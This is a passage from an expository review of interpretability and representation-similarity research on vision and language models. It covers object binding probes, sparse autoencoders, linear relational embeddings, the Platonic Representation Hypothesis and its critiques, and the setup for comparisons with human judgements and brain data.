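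The gap between DINOv2 and CLIP is harder to interpret. The two models learned from different images, and the test may also have favoured DINOv2, which received each picture whole. CLIP takes smaller inputs, so the researchers cut each picture into crops and gave CLIP one crop at a time. If the front and back of a bus fell in different crops, CLIP could not relate them.

DINOv2 seems to represent more than each patch's category. A probe that assigned every patch to a category and then compared the categories did worse than the probe above. In a test picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2-Large distinguished the cars in its middle layers but increasingly merged them towards the final layers. Information about each patch's position also faded in the late layers.

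### How much depends on distance and category

Two patches on the same object are usually close together in the picture, so a probe can score well just by linking nearby patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal changes with distance. For two patches on the same object, d patches apart, the probability that a probe joins them is roughly

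$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In DINOv3, on COCO photographs, this probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted length scale λ was 5.5 patches and the floor c was 0.43. CLIP had a λ of 7.6 and a floor of 0.42, so training on captions and training on images alone produced much the same pattern. The exact value of λ means little, because it varied with the probe and with how Singal grouped the distances.

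The curves were similar for objects of different sizes, but large objects contain more distant pairs. On ADE20K, the probe joined 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, and 61.6% when it covered 64 or more.

The floor seems to reflect category. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories, and matching the pairs for distance or object size didn't remove this gap. A classifier that used only the cosine similarity of the two patches had a gap of 5 to 6 points. At long range, then, some of the probe's apparent ability to tell that two patches belong to the same object probably comes from detecting that they share a category.

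*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts. It compares two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras in the same picture, matching the pairs for the distance and direction between patches. The scores are AUCs, the chance that a same-object pair gets a higher score than a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance alone scored 0.79 before the matching and 0.5 after it. With the pairs matched, the similarity of the patches' representations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models.

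The models' attention heads did better. In each head, every patch has a *query* and a *key*, and it receives the most information from the patches whose keys best match its query. Comparisons based on queries, keys or the resulting attention scored between 0.62 and 0.81. These scores aren't comparable with the 90% for DINOv2, because this test was harder and used no trained probe.

The eight models included ones trained on labels, on captions and on images alone. Even the masked autoencoder must have scored at least 0.62, although Singal's probe of its patch representations scored 0.54, so its earlier low scores may partly reflect which representations the researchers probed. The stricter test also supports the conclusion that labels and captions aren't necessary for learning this relation.

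### Accidents in photographs and cartoons

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* can find categories that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that turns a representation x into a long list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

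ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each representation with only a few. Each entry is a *feature*, and researchers interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the 768-dimensional patch representations of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature didn't respond reliably to all of these, and the ImageNet photographs that activated it most didn't show crashes.

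Another CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images it responded to most strongly showed lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that language helps CLIP group pictures that look different but mean the same thing.

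This is plausible, because captions can use the word "crash" for both a news photograph and a cartoon, while little in DINOv2's training connects the two. But the models also learned from different images, and CLIP's web images may include more cartoons, flags and news photographs. Earlier work had traced most of CLIP's robustness to the variety of its images.

The matched comparison of CLIP and DINO on ten million images is better evidence that captions contribute. The image pairs that only CLIP represented as similar tended to show the same type of object in different styles. The comparison didn't test accidents or countries, though, and it doesn't rule out that a larger image-only model could learn them.

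The search was also one-sided. Stevens and colleagues found interesting features in CLIP by hand and then looked for counterparts in DINOv2, so the search could reveal only what DINOv2 lacks. They didn't count how many features in each model work across visual styles.

The lack of a single feature also doesn't prove that DINOv2 lacks the abstraction. Suppose "crumpled metal" and "smoke" are perpendicular directions in a network's representations, and a picture of a crash has a strength of 1 along each. Describing it with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a "crash" feature if metal and smoke often appear together in the autoencoder's own training images, which in this study came from ImageNet. A more direct test would be to train a linear probe on each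 model's representations to recognise accidents in photographs, then try it on cartoons.

### How often a fact has to appear

Researchers can count how often two things appear together in training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. They studied when a language model starts to represent such a relation in a simple linear form.

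Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns its representation s of "Miles Davis" into a final representation, from which it predicts "trumpet". Call this whole computation F. It passes through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a much simpler formula comes close:

$$F(s) \approx Ws + b$$

A *linear relational embedding* approximates a model's mapping from a subject's representation, s, to the related object's representation, F(s), as Ws + b. To find W and b, researchers compute J, the matrix of slopes describing how F(s) changes with small changes in s, for several example subjects. W is the average of J, and b is the average of F(s) − Js. Merullo and colleagues used eight examples per relation and rescaled W because the average tends to underestimate the slope.

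For some relations, one W and one b work for nearly every subject. This is surprising because a curved function normally needs a different linear approximation in each region. For example, if F(s) = s², the linear approximation at s = 3 is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

To measure how well the formula works, they used it to edit the model's representation of "Miles Davis" in a way meant to make the model answer "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens. The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's *causality*. They preferred this to checking whether the formula and the model give the same answer, because a barely trained model often gives one answer to everything, which the formula can easily match.

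Causality rose with the logarithm of how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. The table gives the average number of co-occurrences at which mean causality passed 0.9. (The paper's abstract swaps the first two figures.)

| Model | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

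The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one. GPT-J isn't directly comparable because it was trained on a different dataset and the researchers counted its co-occurrences in whole documents, which gives slightly higher counts.

How often a relation appeared in the training data mattered more than the stage of training. By 41 billion tokens, out of a dataset of about two trillion, the OLMo models usually already had linear representations of relations that had appeared often enough.

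The evidence for the thresholds is only correlational. Relations with frequent subjects and objects may also be simpler, and models recall them more accurately, so it is hard to tell whether frequency, simplicity or accurate recall makes them linear. In earlier work, a linear formula worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for under 30% of stars and their constellations, and these two relations differ in more than frequency. Some relations also became linear well below the threshold. Training a model on text with extra mentions of chosen pairs would be a better test of whether frequency matters.

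*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that frequency is enough. In the simplest case it considers, a next-word predictor with too few dimensions to keep everything prioritises directions by their frequency multiplied by their usefulness for prediction. A model should then learn the relation between Miles Davis and the trumpet better from a page that says he played it than from one that only mentions both, but Merullo and colleagues count the two pages equally.

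Merullo and colleagues also used this correlation to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" had appeared in training. They trained a regression model to predict the term's frequency from how well a linear formula captured its relations. The estimates were approximate, but much better than ones based only on the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to its answers. The regression model also worked without further fitting on a second language model with different training data. Outsiders could therefore use the method to find gaps in the training data of models whose developers publish the weights but not the data.

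### Taxonomies before and after training on images

Developers build many systems that answer questions about pictures by training a language model further on images and text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven language models with their image-trained versions to see whether the further training changes how a model organises categories such as dog, mammal and animal.

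Training on images hardly changed how the models' unembeddings, their fixed output vectors for words, were organised. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a similarity of 0.95 to 0.99 between the original and image-trained versions. Neither version matched WordNet's hierarchy especially closely, and both scored 0.38 to 0.43. In most pairs, the two versions were also about equally good at answering questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?"

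The image-trained versions were better at using these categories. Qin and colleagues gave both versions written descriptions of scenes, without pictures, and asked questions that required a broader category, such as whether a scene with a dog had any mammals in it. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four matching questions about other categories. The image-trained version did better in all of the seven pairs except LLaVA-1.5 and its base model, Vicuna.

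The scenes came from GQA, a set of questions about pictures. Several of the models had trained on GQA, so the researchers checked for memorised answers. The image-trained models answered 49% to 60% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly without the descriptions and 89% to 99% with them, so memorisation can't explain the improvement.

Practice with this kind of question might still explain the difference between the models, because the extra training included a lot of text about scenes. In the pair Qwen2 and Molmo, only Molmo, the image-trained model, had also learned to follow instructions. Training the original language models on the same text without the images would show how much the images contribute.

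Some evidence suggests that the pictures themselves help. In the one pair examined, the image-trained model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. This link between visual similarity and performance was weaker in the original language model and not statistically significant.

The small change in RSA is also less surprising because the models had already learned their categories from huge amounts of text before they were trained on pictures. A model trained on pictures and text together from the start might organise its categories differently.

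### Testing what a probe finds

Matched controls can reveal when a high score comes from a cue the researchers didn't intend to measure. For example, occluded objects at first seemed 8 to 10 points easier to bind than fully visible ones, but the advantage disappeared when Singal compared only objects of similar size.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained same-object probes on pictures of two identical blobs, so the probes couldn't use colour or shape to tell the blobs apart. They then tested the probes on versions with the patches rotated or shuffled within each object, which breaks up the outline. Accuracy was usually lower on these versions, whether the models were trained on labels, captions or images alone. But it stayed far above the 50.1% the probes would get by always giving the more common answer, so they didn't rely only on a continuous outline.

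They also found attention heads that respond strongly when an outline continues from one patch to the next. When they replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average, the probes often lost more accuracy on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads therefore help produce the information the probes detect, but the experiment doesn't show what the network uses it for.

To measure the effect on other tasks, Li and colleagues disrupted the information that the probe relied on. They isolated that part of each patch's representation in one layer of DINOv2-Large and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline individual objects. Its score for overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

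Shuffling almost any part of a representation might do similar damage, so a second test is more informative. Li and colleagues moved each patch's binding information towards the average for its true object, and the outlining score rose to 37.0%. But they say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

*Objects as Addresses* reports a more targeted change, which edits the part of each patch's query that helps determine which region of the image the patch attends to. Patches on the same object tend to attend to the same region. In DINOv2 and most of the other models tested, the edit redirected a head's attention towards another object.

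Researchers can edit sparse autoencoder features in a similar way. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP, the prediction of a bird classifier built on CLIP's representations changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "sand" in DINOv2 changed the label of a beach to "earth" and "water" but left the rest of the picture almost unaffected. These are selected examples, and they don't involve the accident and country features that seemed to distinguish CLIP from DINOv2.

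The edits by Merullo and colleagues are the strongest evidence that a model uses an abstraction, because they change the language model's own next word and usually succeed for frequent relations. But none of these interventions changes the training data, so they can't show whether captions, labels or repeated facts produced the abstraction.

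## Similarity between vision models and language models

If a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text represent the same things as similar, the form of the data can't explain the agreement. The obvious explanation would be that both kinds of data describe the same world. Researchers usually test for such agreement by giving photographs to one model and their captions to the other, then checking whether both models place the same items close together.

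### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, models infer more of the reality behind them as they grow and train on more data.

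The argument starts from an idealised world, made up of a sequence of distinct events. Every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner receives pairs of pictures and learns to tell pairs taken close together in time from random pairs. At its optimum, the dot product of two representations equals the pictures' pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

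$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \mathrm{PMI}(x_a, x_b) + c$$

Each sentence stands for exactly one event, so two sentences have the same PMI as the corresponding pictures. A learner trained only on sentences therefore learns the same dot products, up to a constant, and the same distances as one trained only on pictures.

Real captions violate the one-to-one assumption, since "a dog chases a cat" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no sentence conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two models' data share will then limit how closely the models agree. The argument also holds only if text mentions events about as often as they happen. People don't write that way; for example, they rarely mention spatial relations in captions.

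Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect the representations of vision and language models to converge further as the models grow. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. The third reason, called the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

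To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, find the k items whose representations are closest to it in model A, and do the same in model B. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all n items:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and k = 2.

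| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Mouse, dog | 0.5 |
| Mouse | Cat, dog | Cat, cheese | 0.5 |
| Cheese | Mouse, dog | Mouse, cat | 0.5 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.7. Randomly chosen neighbours would give an average score of k/(n − 1), or 0.5, so the result is only 0.2 above chance.

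Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models' representations were more similar to those of language models than image-only models' were, but less so after further training on ImageNet labels. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations.

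Huh and colleagues tested the argument about co-occurrence more directly with colours. They built colour representations from how often colours appear near each other in photographs, and compared them with representations from language models. Both roughly matched how similar people perceive colours to be.

But the highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. That score is 16 times what would be expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

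### Searching among 15 million items

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that the small collection made the agreement look more detailed than it was. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as starting points but drew each model's neighbours from much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

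The score expected by chance also falls as the collection grows, and 0.008 is still thousands of times above it. But two models with the same representation would agree on the nearest neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models from the same modality came much closer to this agreement, and their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

A small example shows how agreement can disappear when a collection grows. Suppose a vision model groups dogs mainly by pose, while a language model groups them mainly by breed. Both models look for the nearest neighbours of a sitting poodle:

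| Other items in the collection | k | Vision model chooses | Language model chooses | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running husky, two cars | 1 | Running husky | Running husky | 1 |
| A running husky, a sitting husky, a running poodle, four cars | 1 | Sitting husky | Running poodle | 0 |
| The same | 3 | The other three dogs | The other three dogs | 1 |

In the first row, the models agree only because there is no other dog to choose. In the last row they agree again, because k has grown with the number of dogs. Koepke and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. When they kept k at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured whether models agree about fairly broad groups.

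Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, treat the fall as at least partly a change of scale. When they increased a set of COCO images from 256 to 16,384 with k fixed at 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the set cut this score by about a third, the score between two vision models by about 14%, and the score between language models that differed only in random seed by less than 1%. When k grew in proportion to the set, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other.

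The two papers therefore agree on most of the facts. A larger collection tests similarity in finer detail, and vision and language models agree poorly at that level. Even if this is described as a change of scale, it counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, which requires agreement at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues also tested collections in which each image has up to 11 captions or each caption has up to 12 images. The score fell again, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They attribute the drop mainly to a flaw in the measure. If one image has many captions, a caption's nearest neighbour is often another caption of the same image, while the image has no such near-duplicate.

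### Correcting for chance agreement

CKA needs a larger correction for chance than the neighbour score does. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with their number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Reporting only the best pair of layers raises it further, especially for deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from. Larger language models have more dimensions and more layers, so they can appear to agree more with vision models even if their representations are no more similar.

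To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and recomputed the best score each time. They took a high value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, τ, and rescaled the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a τ of 0.20, while a large one has a CKA of 0.50 and a τ of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.25 for the small model and 0.17 for the large one, so the small model scores higher after correction.

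Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the mutual nearest-neighbour score and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other as they improve, but not about the distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were again 10 items among 1,024, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is about broad groups.

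The correction can also create a misleading trend. The layer with the highest chance score may not be the layer that agrees best with the vision model, and its chance score can grow faster than the real agreement. Shi and colleagues found that this happens in some families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

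| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair of layers, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four model families. They conclude that it is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, so their individual trends are weak evidence either way.

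The neighbour score's trend with model size can depend heavily on whether extreme activations are clipped. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues clipped them, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they didn't. The trend therefore isn't a secure basis for predicting what larger models will do.

### Whether stronger language models still agree more

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict how well the newer ones would agree with DINOv2. When they measured capability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line was less accurate than predicting the newer models' average agreement for each of them. Agreement had levelled off while capability continued to rise. The old trend partly continued when they measured capability by text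 prediction or common-sense sentence completion.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues suggested in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that poor captions had hidden the trend. Wikipedia captions are short and often don't describe the picture. The researchers compared 21 language models with DINOv3, using several sets of captioned images, and correlated the neighbour score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

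| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short machine-written captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Long, detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last two rows can be compared directly because they use the same photographs. Even very short captions preserve the trend if they keep the most important content, so length alone can't explain the trend. The difference between the Wikipedia and DOCCI results is less certain. With 21 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.46 runs from about 0.04 to 0.74, which includes 0.66. The two sets also contain different photographs, so the captions may not be the only cause.

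On DOCCI, agreement also correlated with accuracy on the science questions in ARC (0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge has more in common with what vision models learn than arithmetic skill does. A model's skill at arithmetic is a poor indicator of whether it has learned that forks are usually found near plates.

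The results of Herbst and colleagues largely agree with those of Koepke and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict them. Herbst and colleagues looked for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, which is again about 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues used a million items, the trend with capability disappeared for the nearest 10 neighbours but returned for the nearest 1% of the collection. Stronger language models may therefore match vision models better on broad groups, but not on which two pictures are most alike. Nobody has yet repeated the DOCCI test with millions of equally good captions.

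### How much of the structure is shared

To interpret a score of 0.16 or 0.3, we need to know how well two good models of the same modality agree. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of vision models as this ceiling. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs, for which another model had written captions of about 500 words. Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the ceiling by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA.

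The gap reflects CKA's bias towards the directions with the most variance. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only those directions in each model. With three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Restoring them barely changed the agreement between two vision models or two language models, so the remaining directions contain more than noise. Models of the same kind organise this detail similarly, but vision models organise it differently from language models.

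Theories of co-occurrence predict that the largest directions carry the broadest distinctions, so these are plausibly the ones that vision and language share. Three directions aren't enough to identify close neighbours, though. Herbst and colleagues found that reducing the representations to about 100 dimensions barely lowered the neighbour score on Wikipedia images, but that very strong compression made the score collapse. The language models' full representations had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

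Vision and language models share some fine distinctions within a category, which complicates the idea that they agree on categories and disagree on detail. When Koepke and colleagues compared only photographs within the same ImageNet class, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all photographs together. Agreement between the average representations of whole classes was also high, with an RSA of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Vision and language models may differ most in how they place individual pictures relative to pictures from other classes.

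### What better captions add

If missing information caused the gap, fuller captions should close it. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions increased agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to about 500 words and found that agreement stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words, while it was still well below its ceiling. Language models agreed closely with each other at every caption length, so they weren't simply failing to process long text.

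Koepke and colleagues gave a million Wikipedia images new captions of about 500 words each. This raised the neighbour score overall, but the score still dropped as the collection grew. They conclude that vision models and language models organise the same information differently. That is plausible, but 500 words may still omit a lot that a vision model uses, such as the exact texture of a lawn or the angle of a dog's head.

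Herbst and colleagues compared image-only models with language models that specialise in representing text. On COCO and DOCCI, these pairs had neighbour scores above 0.3. This was higher than the score between CLIP's image and text encoders, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. It was still well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

CLIP's result is less surprising given that its loss doesn't directly reward placing two images as far apart as their captions. CLIP's text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split long captions into pieces and average the results. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model that combines images and text, scored higher than the pairs of separately trained models.

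### Changing the pictures and captions

Researchers can also study what vision and language models share by altering the inputs and seeing when agreement falls. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) did this with 1,000 COCO photographs in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They fitted a linear map from one model's representations to the other's and measured how well it predicted new items. This test is less strict than comparing neighbours, because a linear map needn't preserve distances.

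Rotating the photographs by 15 degrees didn't reduce agreement, and converting them to greyscale had little or no effect. Removing the background reduced agreement, and removing the objects reduced it more. The shared information therefore seems to concern what is in the scene more than its colours or orientation.

The researchers also reduced captions to their nouns or to their nouns and verbs, or scrambled all the words. Each change made it harder to predict the language model's representations from the vision model's, and scrambling had the largest effect. Because scrambling removes only word order, this effect could mean that the models share scene relations, but it could also arise because a scrambled sentence is strange input for a language model and may produce a strange representation. In the other direction, the main language models predicted the vision model's representations about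 as well from scrambled captions as from normal ones, although three additional families of language models did worse with scrambled captions.

To test finer distinctions, He, Trott and Khosla used 1,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose between two images generated from the same prompt. The preferred images agreed better with the text in every pair of models. They take this as evidence that vision and language models share subtle distinctions of meaning. But people may also prefer a picture because it is clearer or better drawn, and such pictures may be easier for a vision model to represent. A stronger test would use pairs of equally clear and well-drawn pictures that differ only in how well they fit the prompt.

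Averaging the representations of several captions of one photograph also improved agreement, with gains continuing up to about ten captions. Averaging the representations of several images generated from one caption helped up to about seven images. Neither kind of averaging helped when the researchers paired images with the wrong captions. Averaging removes details specific to one picture or sentence, so the improvement suggests that vision and language models agree more about a general concept than about particular examples of it.

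### Matching concepts without paired examples

If images and text give concepts the same relations, it should be possible to match pictures to words without captions. Take networks A and B from the RSA example with a dog, a cat and a bus, and suppose nobody knows which of B's vectors stands for which concept. Each of the six possible matchings gives a rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The correct matching gives 1, swapping the dog and the cat gives 0.5, and swapping the dog and the bus gives −1.

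*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) tested whether this correlation is a good guide to the correct matching in real data. It used GloVe, an algorithm similar to word2vec, to build representations of concepts from web text, annotated images and annotated audio, then sampled matchings with different numbers of errors. The table shows how closely a matching's accuracy followed its correlation for text and images.

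| Number of concepts | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

More concepts help because the number of pairwise distances grows much faster than the number of concepts. Ten concepts have 45 distances, while 300 have 44,850, so each concept in the larger set has a more distinctive pattern of relations. Adding audio as a third source also helped, mostly when there were few concepts.

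Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, reduced the correlation by an average of 0.16%, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, reduced it by 1.31%. Swaps within a group are therefore much harder to detect, and the relations identify a concept's group more reliably than the concept itself.

Roads and Love showed that the distances contain a useful signal, but they did not show that a learner could find the right matching among the very large number of possibilities. Most of their analyses also used annotators' names for things in the images, so people had already divided the images into concepts before GloVe learned from them.

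Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, searched for the correct matching between image classes and their names. For each class, they averaged a vision model's representations of its images and a language model's representations of several phrases naming it. Ten classes have about 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough to check them all. They chose the matching that made the distances between classes most similar in the two models. With the best DINOv2 model, this matching was correct for 80% of CIFAR-10's classes. It was correct for 100% of the classes in CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses larger pictures from ImageNet in this test. Random guessing would match 10% of the classes correctly on average.

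This is evidence that the two models relate concepts in similar ways, because DINOv2 was trained without captions and the search used no paired examples. But averaging hundreds of images removes most of the detail in each one, and the ten classes are very different. The researchers also used labels to group the images into classes. When an algorithm grouped them instead, the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.1%.

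On larger problems, the method worked only for selected classes. Schnaus and colleagues chose subsets of ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 in which the vision and language distances already agreed well, and often found accurate matchings for fewer than 40 classes. Choosing those subsets required knowing the correct matching, so the results don't show that the method would work on an arbitrary list of concepts. CLIP did better than DINOv2 on most of the larger problems, which suggests that training on captions makes a vision model's finer distinctions more like those in text.

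Finding the best matching is also difficult. The running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and the solver could no longer guarantee the best matching beyond 40 classes. An almost optimal matching isn't good enough either. In one test with ten classes, a standard approximate method reduced the mismatch considerably but matched only 38% of the classes correctly. Failures on large problems could therefore come from the search as well as from real differences between the models.

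Jha and colleagues (2025) use a different method to translate between representations without paired examples. They require that a representation translated and then translated back match the original. Koepke and colleagues object that successes at matching without pairs come from restricted settings and don't extend to large, varied collections of images and text.

### Broad categories and finer distinctions

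Models seem to learn largely the same broad categories, and the same similarities among them, whether they train on images or text. This would explain why models agree about the nearest 1% of a collection, why a few large directions account for so much of the agreement, and why ten very different classes can be matched without captions. It also supports a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A model trained on either kind of data will probably place dogs nearer to cats than to buses, but the data may still determine whether it places a sitting poodle nearer to another poodle or to another sitting dog.

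The shared categories may not come from the world alone. People choose what to photograph and write about, and many of their photos and much of their writing end up on the same websites. A vision model and a language model could agree partly because both learned from records of the same human interests. Comparing language models with vision models trained on footage that nobody framed or selected, such as recordings from fixed cameras, would help separate these explanations.

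The tests also provide little evidence about whether models represent scene relations similarly. "A dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" have nearly the same neighbours in an ordinary collection, so two models can score well even if they represent who is chasing whom differently. A better test would use Winoground's paired photographs and captions, where both captions contain the same words, to check whether the difference between a vision model's representations of two photographs predicts the difference between a language model's representations of their captions.

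## Comparison with human judgements and brain responses

Vision and language models can have representations that are similar to each other but still differ from people's. Researchers test whether relation-rich data makes a network's concepts more human by comparing its representations with the similarities people report and with brain activity recorded while people look at pictures. Training on captions seems to improve the match with people's judgements more reliably than the match with their brain activity.

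### Odd-one-out choices and brain scans

In an *odd-one-out task*, people see three pictures and pick the one that belongs least with the others. Researchers measure the similarity of two things by how often people leave them together, across many third items. For a network, they find the two items it places closest together and count the third as the odd one out. In the earlier example with a dog, a cat and a bus, the odd one out is the bus for networks A and B, as it would be for most people. For network C, which places the dog closest to the bus, it is the cat. Other studies ask people to rate pairs on a scale, or to arrange pictures so that similar ones are close together.

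For brain responses, most studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. The Natural Scenes Dataset, the most popular source, covers eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 COCO photographs, usually three times each. An *encoding model* predicts a voxel's response y to a picture x from a network's representation f(x), using the weights w that minimise

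$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w\cdot f(x_i)\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures. As with a linear probe, two networks can get similar scores from an encoding model even when the distances between their representations of the pictures are very different, so RSA is the stricter test.

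Neither measure can reach a perfect score, because people disagree and scanners are noisy. The *noise ceiling* is the score a perfect model would get. Suppose a voxel's measured response is its true response plus random noise of equal variance. A model that predicted the true response exactly would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the measurements. A model with a correlation of 0.35 would then explain about a quarter of the variance that a perfect model would. Averaging three viewings of each picture cuts the noise variance to a third and raises the ceiling to 0.87. For similarity judgements, researchers estimate the ceiling from how well each person agrees with the group's average.

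### Brain studies that disagree about captions

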